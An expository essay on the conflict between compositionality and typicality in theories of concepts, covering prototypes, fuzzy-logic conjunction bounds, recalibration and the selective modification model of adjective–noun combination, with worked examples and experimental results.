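# Compositionality versus typicality in logical and geometric representations of concepts

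## What compositionality and typicality each ask of a concept

A theory of human concepts has to account for two of their features, compositionality and typicality. Compositionality means that the contents of a complex concept's parts, together with the way they combine, determine the content of the whole. Anyone who has the concepts "brown" and "cow", and knows how an adjective combines with a noun, can work out what a brown cow is without having seen one. Typicality is how good an example of a concept people judge an item to be. Most people, for instance, judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Representations that handle one of these features well tend to handle the other badly.

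Part of the difficulty is that "concept" means different things in different fields. According to Frixione and Lieto's *Representing Concepts in Formal Ontologies* (2012), psychologists mostly mean the mental representation of a category, which a person uses to sort things and to learn about them, while philosophers mostly mean a component of thoughts. Anyone who studies sorting immediately encounters typicality, and anyone who studies thoughts immediately encounters compositionality. In knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with writing down in a formal language what a program should know, a designer wants both. Frixione and Lieto point out that an entry for "dog" that leaves out the fact that dogs usually bark is a bad entry for many applications, although barking is not part of any definition of a dog.

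### Definitions

On the classical theory, a concept is a definition made up of conditions that are individually necessary (every member meets each one) and jointly sufficient (whatever meets them all is a member). Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, use the example of a square, which is a closed figure with four sides, equal sides and equal angles. The conditions must also be essential, which is a stronger requirement than being true of every member. If no bachelor wore a wedding band, going without one would be true of every bachelor, but it would not help make him a bachelor, as being unmarried does.

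A concept's extension is the set of things that fall under it. A definition settles the extension completely, which makes definitions useful in law. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (2024), the psychologist James Hampton recalls a judge telling his jury in London the conditions for being guilty of receiving stolen goods: the accused had the property, someone had previously stolen it, and the accused knew it was stolen. Definitions also combine easily. To define "black cat", one joins the conditions for "black" to those for "cat".

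In his *Philosophical Investigations* of 1953, Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that most everyday concepts have definitions, and his best-known example was "game". Smith and Medin consider several features that might define a game. Solitaire shows that a game needs neither competition between teams nor two players, and ring-around-a-rosy shows that it doesn't need a winner. Amusement is neither necessary nor sufficient, since professional footballers may not find their matches amusing, and whistling can amuse without being a game. Wittgenstein proposed that games are related by family resemblance, meaning that one game shares some features with a second, which shares different ones with a third, and no feature need be common to them all.

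Smith and Medin deny that the failure to define "game" refutes the classical theory. They argue that the failure only reflects progress so far, that one good definition would overturn it, and that people may have been looking among visible features when they should have looked among abstract ones. Their logic is correct, but psychologists abandoned the theory mainly for a different reason, which came from experiments.

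### Better and worse examples

In the early 1970s Eleanor Rosch began asking people how well various items fitted their idea of a category, which they found easy to do. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis 1999) reproduces some of her results for fruit, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Apple scored 1.3, strawberry 2.3, fig 4.7 and olive 6.2. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch 1975) reports a larger study with 209 students and ten categories of 50 to 60 items each. Rosch explained to the students that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which they would rather own. When she split the raters randomly into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at .97 or higher. The ratings also predict behaviour. People confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is, and they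 make more mistakes about atypical items.

Definitions do not easily explain these findings. If a bird is anything that meets the conditions for being a bird, robins and penguins meet them equally, and it is hard to see why people would rank them or take longer to judge one than the other.

Where the rankings come from was the question for Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*. They took twenty items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and gave 400 students ninety seconds per item to write down its attributes, with twenty students describing each item. An attribute then earned one point for every item in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score was the total over its attributes:

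score(item) = Σ n(a), summed over every attribute a of the item,

where n(a) is the number of items in the category, from 1 to 20, that have attribute a. "Has legs" therefore does a lot for a piece of furniture if most furniture has legs, and little if hardly any does. Items with high scores were the ones that other people had rated typical. The rank correlation between score and typicality ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

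The same lists supported Wittgenstein's suspicion. In four of the six categories only one attribute held of all twenty items, and in the other two none did. Even an attribute shared by every item could be useless as a definition, such as "you eat it" for fruit. The typical members, however, had much in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared 2, while for fruit the counts were 16 and 0. When audiences heard these results, they kept insisting that all furniture must have some feature in common. Rosch and Mervis suspected that they were thinking of typical furniture, such as chairs and sofas, which does share many attributes.

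A correlation in categories that people already know cannot show what causes what, so the pair also built artificial categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. Strings that overlapped more with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people rated them as more typical.

### Prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists have two main explanations for such rankings. People may store a prototype (sometimes called a stereotype), which summarizes the properties that members of a concept usually have, or they may store exemplars, which are remembered individual members.

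*Concepts as Prototypes* (Hampton, 2006) describes the prototype account, on which a person compares an item with the summary and counts it as a member if the match passes some threshold. The further the match is past the threshold, the more typical the item. Laurence and Margolis give a toy version with six features of birds: flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees, eats insects. An item gains a point for each feature it has and loses one for each it lacks. A robin scores 6. A chicken, which only lays eggs, scores 1 − 5 = −4, and a vulture, which they credit only with flying and nesting in trees, scores 2 − 4 = −2. Real models give some features more weight than others, and the threshold must be low enough for a chicken to count as a bird.

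On the exemplar account, a person remembers individual members of a category and stores no summary of them. They compare a new animal with the birds, fish and other animals they remember, and put it in the category whose remembered members it resembles most on average. A robin is then typical because it resembles many remembered birds.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart by experiment. Michael Posner and Steven Keele showed people distorted versions of a pattern of nine dots, and people later classified the original pattern easily although they had never seen it. A stored summary would explain this result, but so would a store of exemplars, because the original resembles all of its distortions. Learners may also differ. Hampton reports that in similar experiments some people test rules, some memorise individual cases, and some learn nothing. Rosch herself warned in 1978 that typicality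 effects do not imply that people represent concepts as prototypes, which she doubted.

### Typicality and degree of membership

A penguin is fully a bird, but not a typical one. Degree of membership is the extent to which an item belongs to a concept, and it is easy to confuse with typicality because the same numerical scale seems to suit both.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, separated typicality from degree of membership by testing concepts whose definitions everybody knows: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People still rated 8 a better even number than 34, and they were quicker to confirm that 8 is even. When asked outright whether being an even number comes in degrees, every subject said that it is all or nothing, yet they still tended to call 8 the better example.

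Armstrong and her colleagues concluded that graded ratings are no evidence of how a concept is structured, since people give them even for concepts that have a definition. Laurence and Margolis think this conclusion is too strong. A person may really have a prototype of a grandmother, with grey hair and home-made cookies, but treat those features only as usual signs of being one. Tina Turner is a grandmother even though she lacks them. On both views, a typicality rating does not measure the degree to which an item belongs to a category.

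Some concepts have uncertain members. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, found that people agree that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but disagree about bookends, and often change their own answer from one session to the next. According to Hampton, the typicality rating of most borderline items predicts how likely people are to count them as members. Clear members can still differ in typicality, even though they all fully belong to the category.

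People do not always keep the distinction cleanly. Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that some educated adults classified 798 as odd, and a sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798. People made such mistakes without time pressure, and even when they could state the full definition. So although the odd-number study shows that the two questions can have different answers, it does not show that people keep a perfect definition separate from a prototype.

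### Thoughts with reusable parts

The case for compositionality starts from what people can think. Its standard statement is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), an attack on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units that pass activation to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such networks cannot explain two facts about thought unless they merely implement a symbol system.

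One fact is productivity, which means that people have finite minds yet seem able to understand an unlimited number of new thoughts. *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example of a "trout flashlight", which a reader can take to be a flashlight for catching trout without having seen the phrase before. A finite memory can't store an endless list of thoughts, but it can store parts and rules for joining them, which can produce endless thoughts if the rules also apply to their own results.

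Connectionists could reject the premise that people's linguistic capacity is unlimited, as David Rumelhart and James McClelland did. They observed that people struggle with sentences as short as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which one would not expect if the capacity were unlimited. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and pointed out that children can follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built despite its long chain of clauses. Still, they accepted that the argument rests on an idealisation, and they relied mainly on a fact that doesn't require one.

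That fact is systematicity, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that the cat chases a rat can also think that a rat chases the cat. A tourist may memorise one of these sentences from a phrase book without knowing how to say the other, but this never happens to a native speaker. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by proposing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind equipped for one already has everything it needs for the other. They extend the claim to animals, but acknowledge that this is a bet.

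The parts that thoughts share must also keep the same content from one thought to the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this the principle of compositionality, according to which a word makes about the same contribution to every expression that contains it. "Kick the bucket" breaks the principle, so knowing the words does not help anyone understand the idiom. "Brown cow" follows it, since something is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and a cow.

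The connectionist Paul Smolensky had suggested that the content of "coffee" changes with context, and that its various meanings bear only a family resemblance to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an example: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something merely similar in each sentence, nothing would guarantee the conclusion. This seems a good reply where logical inference is involved, but it does not show that every word keeps the same meaning across contexts, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves called it uncertain exactly how compositional natural languages are. The argument also leaves open whether the stable content of a part is a definition, a prototype or something else.

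### A little notation

Logic gives the plainest model of concepts that combine. Description logics are a family of formal languages for defining concepts and stating which concepts include which. The Web Ontology Language, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium endorses for giving web data a meaning that programs can reason with, belongs to this family. Each concept in a description logic has a set of things as its extension, and two symbols are enough to begin with:

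- C ⊑ D means "every C is a D". It is true when the extension of C lies wholly inside the extension of D.
- C ⊓ D means "both C and D". Its extension is the overlap of the two sets.

A farmyard has three animals: Bella, a brown cow; Clover, a white cow; and Rusty, a brown dog. The extension of Cow is {Bella, Clover} and the extension of Brown is {Bella, Rusty}, so the extension of Brown ⊓ Cow is {Bella}. The statement Cow ⊑ Brown is false because Clover is white. The statement Brown ⊓ Cow ⊑ Cow is true in any farmyard, because everything in the overlap of two sets belongs to both. The new concept can be combined with another, as in Old ⊓ (Brown ⊓ Cow), and this can be repeated without end.

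These logics do not represent typicality. Robin ⊑ Bird and Penguin ⊑ Bird place robins and penguins in the same set without distinguishing how typical they are, and a single penguin makes Bird ⊑ Flier false. Their designers accepted this loss to keep inference clean. A prototype ranks the robin above the penguin, but prototypes have no operation as simple as ⊓. In an example that Fodor made famous, a typical pet fish resembles neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

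## Why a degree of truth cannot measure typicality in a combined concept

Logic can make room for typicality by letting truth come in degrees. "This is a bird" could be truer of a robin than of a penguin, and the degree of truth would serve as the typicality score. Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy set theory, published in 1965, provided suitable mathematics. In this theory, a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 (not at all) and 1 (fully), and a rule fixes its degree in a combined set from its degrees in the parts. According to Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*, most psychologists who favoured prototypes endorsed the theory as an account of how concepts combine. It was attractive because the same numbers that rank the robin above the penguin would also give a typicality ranking for any combined concept.

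The year before, in *On the adequacy of prototype theory as a theory of concepts*, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith had argued that this plan fails on ordinary phrases.

### The argument

Write C(x) for the statement that x is a C. The argument then has four steps:

1. The typicality of x in the concept C is the degree to which C(x) is true.
2. A striped apple is a thing that is striped and an apple, so "x is a striped apple" is exactly as true as the conjunction "x is striped and x is an apple".
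3. A conjunction is never truer than either of its parts.
4. Therefore nothing can be more typical of "striped apple" than it is of "apple".

An apple with bold stripes is a better example of a striped apple than of an apple, which contradicts the conclusion, so at least one premise must be false. The second premise, which treats a combined concept as a conjunction, fails for some phrases, since an apartment dog is a dog but not an apartment. But it holds for striped apples, which are both striped and apples, and for pet fish, which are both pets and fish. The third premise is hard to give up, because "p and q" requires everything "p" requires and more. The first premise, which equates typicality with truth, is therefore most likely the false one.

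In Zadeh's version the rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two degrees:

(A and B)(x) = min(A(x), B(x)).

Smith and Osherson apply the minimum rule, which gives a combined concept the lower of its parts' degrees, to a pet guppy that is a pet to degree 0.70 and a fish to degree 0.80. The rule makes the guppy a pet fish to degree 0.70, and so less typical of pet fish than of fish. Intuitively, the guppy is more typical of pet fish than of either pets or fish.

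Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, use a picture of a polka-dot zebra called Pina. She is an excellent polka-dot zebra and a poor zebra, so they give her these values:

polka-dot zebra(Pina) = 0.97

zebra(Pina) = 0.2

Under the minimum rule, Pina's score as a polka-dot zebra cannot exceed her score of 0.2 as a zebra, however high her score as a polka-dot thing. The same problem arises for any item that scores higher for the phrase than for the noun, whatever the exact figures.

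### Other ways to calculate "and"

Replacing the minimum rule with either of two others from fuzzy logic would not raise Pina's score as a polka-dot zebra. One multiplies the two degrees. The other, Łukasiewicz's rule, adds them and subtracts 1, and returns 0 if the result is negative. Suppose Pina scores 0.5 as a polka-dot thing. The minimum rule makes her a polka-dot zebra to degree 0.2, multiplication to degree 0.1, and Łukasiewicz's rule to degree 0. If she scores 1 as a polka-dot thing, all three rules give 0.2, her score as a zebra, and none can give more.

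The reason is general. Write a ∗ b for the degree of "A and B" when the parts have degrees a and b. Fuzzy logicians require two things of any such rule: joining a statement to a complete truth leaves its degree unchanged (a ∗ 1 = a), and making one part less true never makes the whole truer. Since b is at most 1,

a ∗ b ≤ a ∗ 1 = a,

and by the same reasoning a ∗ b ≤ b. Lieto and colleagues state the bound for logics in general, provided that their truth values have a suitable order.

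Probabilities obey the same bound. Every polka-dot zebra is a zebra, so an animal can't be more likely to be a polka-dot zebra than to be a zebra. Lieto and colleagues therefore extend the argument to Bayesian networks, which model how the probabilities of different things depend on one another. But the bound applies only to the probability that an animal falls under a concept, not to the probability that it has certain features given that it falls under the concept. The probability of polka dots is close to 0 among zebras and is 1 among polka-dot zebras. A psychologist who measured typicality in this second way could give Pina a high score for "polka-dot zebra" and a low one for "zebra" without contradiction.

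Kamp and Partee (1995) proposed a more thorough replacement for fuzzy logic in *Prototype theory and compositionality*. They argued that many of the problems Osherson and Smith had found were faults of fuzzy logic itself. For example, if something is an apple to degree 0.5, it is also a non-apple to degree 0.5, so under the minimum rule the contradiction "it is an apple and it is not an apple" is half true.

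Kamp and Partee preferred supervaluation theory, an account of vague words. Suppose that men under 170 cm are clearly not tall and men over 180 cm clearly are. A speaker could make "tall" precise by drawing a line anywhere between these heights, and each such line is called a completion. A statement is true if it is true on every completion, and false if it is false on every completion. "He is tall and he is not tall" is therefore false, since it is false wherever the line falls. A statement's degree of truth is the share of completions on which it is true. In an example from Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, a man of 172 cm is tall to degree 0.2, because a fifth of the possible lines fall below his height.

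This removes the contradictions, but Kamp and Partee acknowledged that the bound remains. Any completion that makes something a striped apple also makes it an apple, so the share of completions that make it a striped apple cannot exceed the share that make it an apple.

### The round square

All these rules fail because they limit how high the phrase can score. A rule without that limit, such as an average, would be an odd rule for "and", and Osherson and Smith showed in 1982 that it would fail too. Their example was a drawing of a figure halfway between a circle and a square. As Hampton and Jönsson (2012) describe it in *Typicality and Compositionality*, people may consider the figure as good a circle as it is a square, yet it is a much better round square than round circle.

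Suppose the figure is round to degree r, and is a circle and a square to the same degree d. A rule f that uses only the degrees of the two component concepts gives f(r, d) for both "round circle" and "round square", but the right answers differ. So no such rule can be correct, whether it is a minimum, an average or any other formula.

The example depends on intuitions about a peculiar figure and two peculiar phrases, since "round circle" is redundant and "round square" is strictly a contradiction. People may reinterpret the words to make sense of them. Hampton and Jönsson similarly suggest that "round circle" reduces to "circle", while "round square" leads people to imagine something part round and part square. The rule cannot account for this, because people need to know what the words mean to reinterpret them, and the numbers r and d do not contain that information. Smith, Osherson and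 other psychologists therefore turned to models that combine the properties in the two concepts. In the selective modification model, for example, the adjective changes one part of the noun's prototype.

### What people's ratings show

Osherson and Smith noted that their 1981 examples rested only on their own intuitions, so they tested the minimum rule on people with no theory to defend. They first sorted phrases by whether the adjective counts for or against the noun applying to a thing. Being brown counts against something being an apple, being red counts in favour, and being unsliced makes little difference.

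They then showed pictures of 48 objects to three groups of 20 people. One group heard a noun before each picture and rated how good an example of the noun the object was. Another group heard an adjective and rated how good an example the pictured property was, for instance how good a brown. The remaining group heard the whole phrase. Everyone had ten seconds for each judgement and used a ten-point scale on which higher numbers meant better examples. For pictures that fitted the phrase, such as a brown apple after the words "brown apple", the average ratings were:

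| What the adjective tells about the noun | Example | Adjective alone | Noun alone | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | unsliced apple | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| Counts in favour | red apple | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| Counts against | brown apple | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

Smith and Osherson had expected the minimum rule to work for phrases like "unsliced apple", but the ratings exceeded its prediction by 1.40 points. For phrases like "brown apple" they exceeded it by 4.98 points, about half the scale. Multiplying the degrees would lower the predictions further. Averaging them gives about 5.2 for the brown apples, which is also far too low. Taking the larger degree fits the first two rows reasonably well but fails on the third. It also leaves no obvious rule for "or", because fuzzy logic already uses the larger degree for that.

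Smith and Osherson learned less from pictures that did not fit the phrase. The minimum rule worked well for a picture of a brown apple rated against "red apple", but only because most people gave it 0 both as an example of red and as an example of a red apple. Smith and Osherson attributed this to their choice of pictures and remarked that reddish-brown apples might have received fewer zeros. The three separate groups may also have used the scale differently, but a general difference between groups would not explain why the gap was so much larger when the adjective counted against the noun.

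*Critical typicality* (Winter 2017) reports that a 1984 study by the same pair again found that people rated brown apples higher as brown apples than as apples or as brown things. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect, or the guppy effect after its most famous example. But when Gert Storms and colleagues tested the guppy in 1998, it did not show the effect, although other items in their study did. Hampton and Jönsson compare this to Stigler's law of eponymy, which says that discoveries are not named after their discoverers. The argument does not depend on the guppy, because any single item that people reliably rate higher for the phrase than for one of its parts refutes the bound.

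### Stripes for an apple

Kamp and Partee's own remedy, which they call recalibration, was to adjust what "striped" contributes to the phrase. As Fodor (1998) explains in the chapter *Prototypes and Compositionality*, even the best striped apple is a poor example of a striped thing compared with a zebra, but it is as good an example as an apple can be. Its stripes should therefore be judged against those of other apples.

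The rescaling might work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose that on a general scale of stripedness a zebra scores 1, a plain apple 0 and the most boldly striped apple 0.4. Dividing every apple's score by 0.4 gives a scale of "striped for an apple" that runs from 0 to 1. The most boldly striped apple now scores 1, and an apple that scored 0.3 on the general scale scores 0.75.

This removes the upper limit that "striped" set for the phrase, but "apple" still sets one, because a boldly striped apple is still an untypical apple. Removing that limit too requires replacing the apple's typicality with its degree of membership, which is 1. Kamp and Partee provided a basis for this substitution by distinguishing concepts whose prototype determines their extension from concepts whose extension and prototype are independent.

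People adjust the meaning of a colour word to suit the noun. Winter describes an experiment by Lee in which participants saw the same gingery hue on a woman's hair and on a car, and 92% accepted the description "red hair" but only 17% accepted "red car". They were judging whether the words applied, so the noun affects what counts as red, as well as which reds are typical.

Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red Herring and the pet fish*, rejected the repair and argued that prototypes fail to combine even in the most trivial examples. They objected, as Fodor does again in his chapter, that the new scale depends on knowledge that comes from neither the parts of the phrase nor their arrangement. In the calculation above, someone had to know that apples reach only 0.4, and neither "striped" nor "apple" supplies that figure. Fodor gives the example of fire engines. If people happen to paint them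 in unusual shades of red, then typical fire-engine red is not typical red, and one finds this out by learning about fire engines. He therefore denies that recalibration is composition.

The fire engine may not be his best case. A prototype theorist can reply that the funny shade is part of the prototype of a fire engine, and that anyone who has this prototype already knows the shade. The striped apple is harder to answer, because someone who has never seen one can understand the phrase without knowing how striped an apple can get.

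Fodor also argues that the proposal is circular. To compare an apple's stripes with those of the right things, a person must already know that the phrase applies to things that are both striped and apples. That knowledge comes from the composition of the phrase, so recalibration cannot be what makes concepts compose. Fodor says he does not know what recalibration is for, but it may have a use. After people work out by ordinary conjunction which things are striped apples, they still have to judge which of them are good examples, and recalibration may describe how they do that.

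Winter suggests a related method that uses only the typicality rankings of the two parts. For "red hair", it takes the hair colours that are more typical than their neighbours on the colour scale, such as black, brown, blond and ginger, and picks the one most typical of red, which is ginger. No colour is especially typical of cars, so for "red car" it picks a pure red. The argument from the round square does not apply to this method, because it uses the whole ranking of hair colours and not just the scores of the item at hand. James Hampton noticed that the method may pick ginger or black for "green hair", so it needs a correction for that case. Winter leaves "pet fish" for later work because pets and fish vary in many respects at once.

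### Two measures instead of one

Osherson and Smith themselves concluded that typicality and degree of membership are different quantities, and in 1997 they argued for this more fully, as Hampton describes. Besides pointing to robins and penguins, they argued that degree of membership stops at 1 while typicality has no upper limit. An excellent apple that is perfectly red is an even better red apple. If it is also round and shiny, it is better still as a round, shiny, red apple, and one can keep adding adjectives. Similarly, a bully can always become more typical by becoming more hateful.

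Hampton replies that two measures with different limits may still depend on the same thing. As x increases, eˣ grows without limit while eˣ/(1 + eˣ) never reaches 1, yet x determines both. Similarly, every piano note above a certain point is clearly high, and although pitch keeps rising beyond that point, it still determines which notes are high. Hampton thinks that similarity to a prototype likewise determines both how typical an item is and whether it belongs to a concept. He supports this with data on 482 items in 17 categories, where acceptance as a member rises with typicality along an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

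Hampton is right that the different limits do not prove different sources, but his model still assigns membership and typicality different values, which is enough to escape the bound. A more serious difficulty is that people's judgements of membership don't always obey logic either. In one of Hampton's earlier studies, people were more willing to call chess a sport which is also a game than to call it both a sport and a game in separate questions. Osherson and Smith wanted to safeguard "classical logic, with its limpid and sensible rules", but those rules may be a better account of how people ought to classify chess than of how they actually classify it.

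With separate measures of truth and typicality, Pina's scores no longer conflict. She is a zebra to degree 1 and a polka-dot thing to degree 1, so by the rule for "and" she is a polka-dot zebra to degree 1. Her 0.97 and 0.2 measure typicality, to which that rule does not apply. Lieto and colleagues conclude more broadly that representations built on logic are unlikely to be compatible with typicality effects, and they propose a geometric treatment of Pina instead. But their inequality refutes only representations in which the typicality of x in C is the truth value of C(x). The round square example also rules out computing the typicality of a phrase from an item's two scores alone. Neither result prevents a logic from having a separate symbol for "typical", and in such a logic "Pina is a typical polka-dot zebra" and "Pina is not a typical zebra" could both be true.

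## How the prototype of a phrase can be computed from its words

Someone can judge whether a guppy is a good example of a pet fish by first working out what pet fish are usually like, which gives them a prototype for the phrase, and then comparing the guppy with that prototype. This comparison does not use the guppy's separate scores as a pet and as a fish. The guppy can therefore resemble a pet fish more than it resembles either a pet or a fish, and the bound on conjunctions does not apply.

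*Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) argues that people must compute the prototype of an unfamiliar phrase from what they know about its words. The selective modification model describes how they might do this for a phrase made of an adjective and a noun.

### Votes for red and votes for brown

In this model, a prototype has attributes, such as colour, and each attribute has possible values, such as red, green and brown. People need to know which values belong to the same attribute, or they could not tell that a blueberry is a nonred fruit because it is blue, not because it is round. Each value has a number of votes, which is higher if the value is common among members of the concept or easy to notice. Each attribute has a weight, called its diagnosticity, which measures how useful the attribute is for telling members of the concept from members of contrasting concepts.

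A person who hears "red apple" makes three changes to the prototype of an apple:

1. They find the attribute that the adjective describes, which is colour.
2. They move all the votes for colour to red.
3. They increase the diagnosticity of colour.

The reason for the third change is that apples have to be told apart from things like oranges, but red apples have to be told apart from green apples, and only colour helps with that. Smith and colleagues illustrate the changes with invented numbers, in which the weight of colour doubles:

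| Attribute | Apple | Red apple | Brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | weight 1: red 25, green 5 | weight 2: red 30 | weight 2: brown 30 |
| Shape | weight 0.5: round 15, cylindrical 5 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Texture | weight 0.25: smooth 25, rough 5 | unchanged | unchanged |

To measure an item's similarity to the prototype, and so its typicality, the model uses the contrast rule, which the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1977. Under this rule, shared features make two things more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar:

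Sim(P, I) = a·f(P ∩ I) − b·f(P − I) − c·f(I − P).

Here P is the prototype and I the item. P ∩ I contains the features they share, P − I those that only the prototype has, and I − P those that only the item has. The function f measures how important a set of features is, and a, b and c are weights. In the apple example all three weights are 1, each vote counts as one feature, and f multiplies the number of votes by the diagnosticity of the attribute.

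A typical red apple, for example, has 30 votes for red, 20 for round and 30 for smooth. It shares 25 red votes with the apple prototype. The prototype has 5 green votes that the red apple lacks, and the red apple has 5 extra red votes, so colour contributes 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 15. By the same method, shape contributes 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) = 2.5 and texture 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 3.75, for a total of 21.25.

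A brown apple with the same shape and texture shares no colour votes with the prototype, so colour contributes 1 × (0 − 30 − 30) = −60 and the total is −53.75. Against "brown apple", however, all its colour votes match. Colour then contributes 2 × 30 = 60, and the total is 66.25. The full results are:

| Item | As an apple | As a red apple | As a brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21.25 | 66.25 | −113.75 |
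| Brown apple | −53.75 | −113.75 | 66.25 |

The red apple gains 45 points from the matching adjective and the brown apple gains 120. The model therefore produces the conjunction effect, and the effect is larger when the adjective names a property that makes the noun less likely to apply, as Smith and Osherson found with pictures. In the model, a brown apple is also as typical of brown apples as a red apple is of red apples, and these two ratings were close in the picture experiment.

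These results do not depend on arbitrarily doubling the weight of colour. If the weight stayed at 1, each apple would score 36.25 against its own phrase. The red apple would gain 15 points and the brown apple 90, so moving the votes alone produces both effects.

### Tests with fruit and vegetables

To test the model, Smith and colleagues replaced the invented numbers with measured ones. Thirty students listed the properties of 15 fruits, as in Rosch and Mervis's study, and thirty others did the same for 15 vegetables. A value received one vote for each student who mentioned it, and averaging the votes over the 15 fruits gave the prototype of a fruit. The diagnosticity of an attribute depended on how well it separated the fruits from the vegetables. It was 0.84 for the way people eat the item and 0.44 for its outside colour.

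Thirty more students then rated how good an example each item was of "fruit" or "vegetable", alone and with "red", "white", "round" or "long". The correlation between the predicted and actual ratings averaged about 0.70 over the ten concepts and 0.88 over the four vegetable phrases. This is a good result, since the predictions came from lists of properties written by students who were not judging typicality.

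The model's predictions correlated poorly with people's ratings for "white fruit" (0.35) and "long fruit" (0.11). Smith and colleagues blamed their choice of fruits, because 11 of the 15 scored below 2 out of 10 for each phrase, which left little variation to predict. The fruits that people rated most typical of white fruit were coconut, apple and pear, which are white only on the inside, whereas the model used outside colour. This explanation is plausible. When a second study kept only "red" and "round", the average correlation for the phrases was 0.94. In a third study, which mixed some vegetables in with the fruits and vice versa, it was 0.81.

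These figures call for caution because the researchers chose the weights a, b and c, and the size of the boost to diagnosticity, to make the correlations as high as possible. The best boost varied from 2.7 in one study to 39 in another. They also calculated each correlation within a single concept, so it does not show whether the model correctly predicts how an item's rating changes from the noun to the phrase. The tomato's rating rose as it should, from 6.40 as a vegetable to 8.50 as a red vegetable, but the strawberry's fell from 9.14 as a fruit to 8.57 as a red fruit. The strawberry's rating had little room to rise, but nothing in the model explains why it fell.

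In the third study, the noun still affected judgments of red fruit, so the boost is not so large that people judge by redness alone. Ratings for "red fruit" correlated 0.93 with ratings for "red" when ratings for "fruit" were held constant, and 0.65 with ratings for "fruit" when ratings for "red" were held constant.

A fourth study added adverbs. In the extended model, "very" multiplies the votes for red by a number above 1, "slightly" by a number between 0 and 1, and "non" by zero or a negative number. The best multiplier for "non" was about −0.6, which fits the ranking for "nonred fruit" being nearly the reverse of the ranking for "red fruit". For fruit, the average correlation fell from 0.92 with an adjective alone to 0.78 with one adverb and 0.54 with two. The model did worst on "very slightly", partly because the students' own ratings were less consistent with two adverbs.

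Some adjectives do not fit the model. "Upside-down" describes orientation, an attribute that the prototype of a fruit probably lacks. "Fake" changes an apple's texture, origin and taste but not its colour or shape.

The round square is also a problem for Smith and colleagues' model. They discuss a solid version, an object halfway between a block and a ball, which seems a better round block than round ball. In their model, "round" moves all the shape votes to round in both cases, so the object should match both phrases equally well. They suggest that people may leave some of the block's votes on square, which would make the object a better match for "round block". If so, the most typical round block is not perfectly round, a prediction they had not yet tested.

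### Wooden spoons and straight bananas

The model is "selective" because a simple adjective changes only one attribute. *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988) argues that this is wrong, and its best-known example is the wooden spoon. If "wooden" changes only the material, wooden and metal spoons do not differ in size, so whichever kind is more typical of spoons in general must also be more typical of large spoons and of small spoons.

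Medin and Shoben asked 25 students to rate spoons. Small metal spoons averaged 7.44 and small wooden ones 2.44, while large metal spoons averaged 4.68 and large wooden ones 7.14. People know that wooden spoons are mostly for stirring and tend to be large, so they also infer something about size from the word "wooden". Medin and Shoben found violations of this kind for 19 of the 20 nouns they tested.

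Smith and colleagues replied that "wooden spoon" is a familiar phrase, so people may know the size of wooden spoons from having used them. If so, the ratings are weak evidence of how people combine concepts. Smith and colleagues also accepted that an adjective may affect attributes other than the one it names, since brownish apples are often shrivelled and less sweet. They suggested that these effects are smaller than the main change and may come after it.

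The point about familiarity is reasonable for spoons, but it does not apply to another of Medin and Shoben's experiments, which used things hardly anyone has seen. Of 24 students, 23 estimated that at most one banana in a hundred is straight, and 23 said the same of boomerangs. Yet 14 other students gave a straight banana 3.79 and a straight boomerang 1.14 when rating, from 0 to 10, how far each would still belong to its category. If votes reflect how often a value occurs, "curved" should have about as many votes for bananas as for boomerangs.

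A defender of the model could say that shape is more diagnostic of boomerangs. Medin and Shoben found this argument plausible for boomerangs but less so for yellow cherries (4.29) and yellow blood (1.86), though they had no direct evidence on diagnosticity. They think people use their knowledge of causes, and that a boomerang's curve matters because people can see what the curve is for.

When students chose the most similar pair from white, grey and black, 73% of those who considered hair chose white and grey, while 57% of those who considered clouds chose grey and black. Knowledge of causes may also explain this difference, since ageing turns hair grey and then white, and storms bring grey and black clouds. A prototype that consists only of votes and weights cannot represent such knowledge.

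### What a pet fish inherits

When a phrase combines two nouns, it is less obvious which concept should modify the other. Hampton proposed the composite prototype model for these cases in *The combination of prototype concepts*. A person who forms the concept "pet fish" starts with all the properties of both pets and fish. A property's importance for the phrase is roughly the average of its importance for each concept. If being lovable is fairly important for pets and irrelevant to fish, it will have middling importance for pet fish, and the person may drop it. A property that is necessary for one of the concepts stays necessary for the phrase, however unimportant it is for the other.

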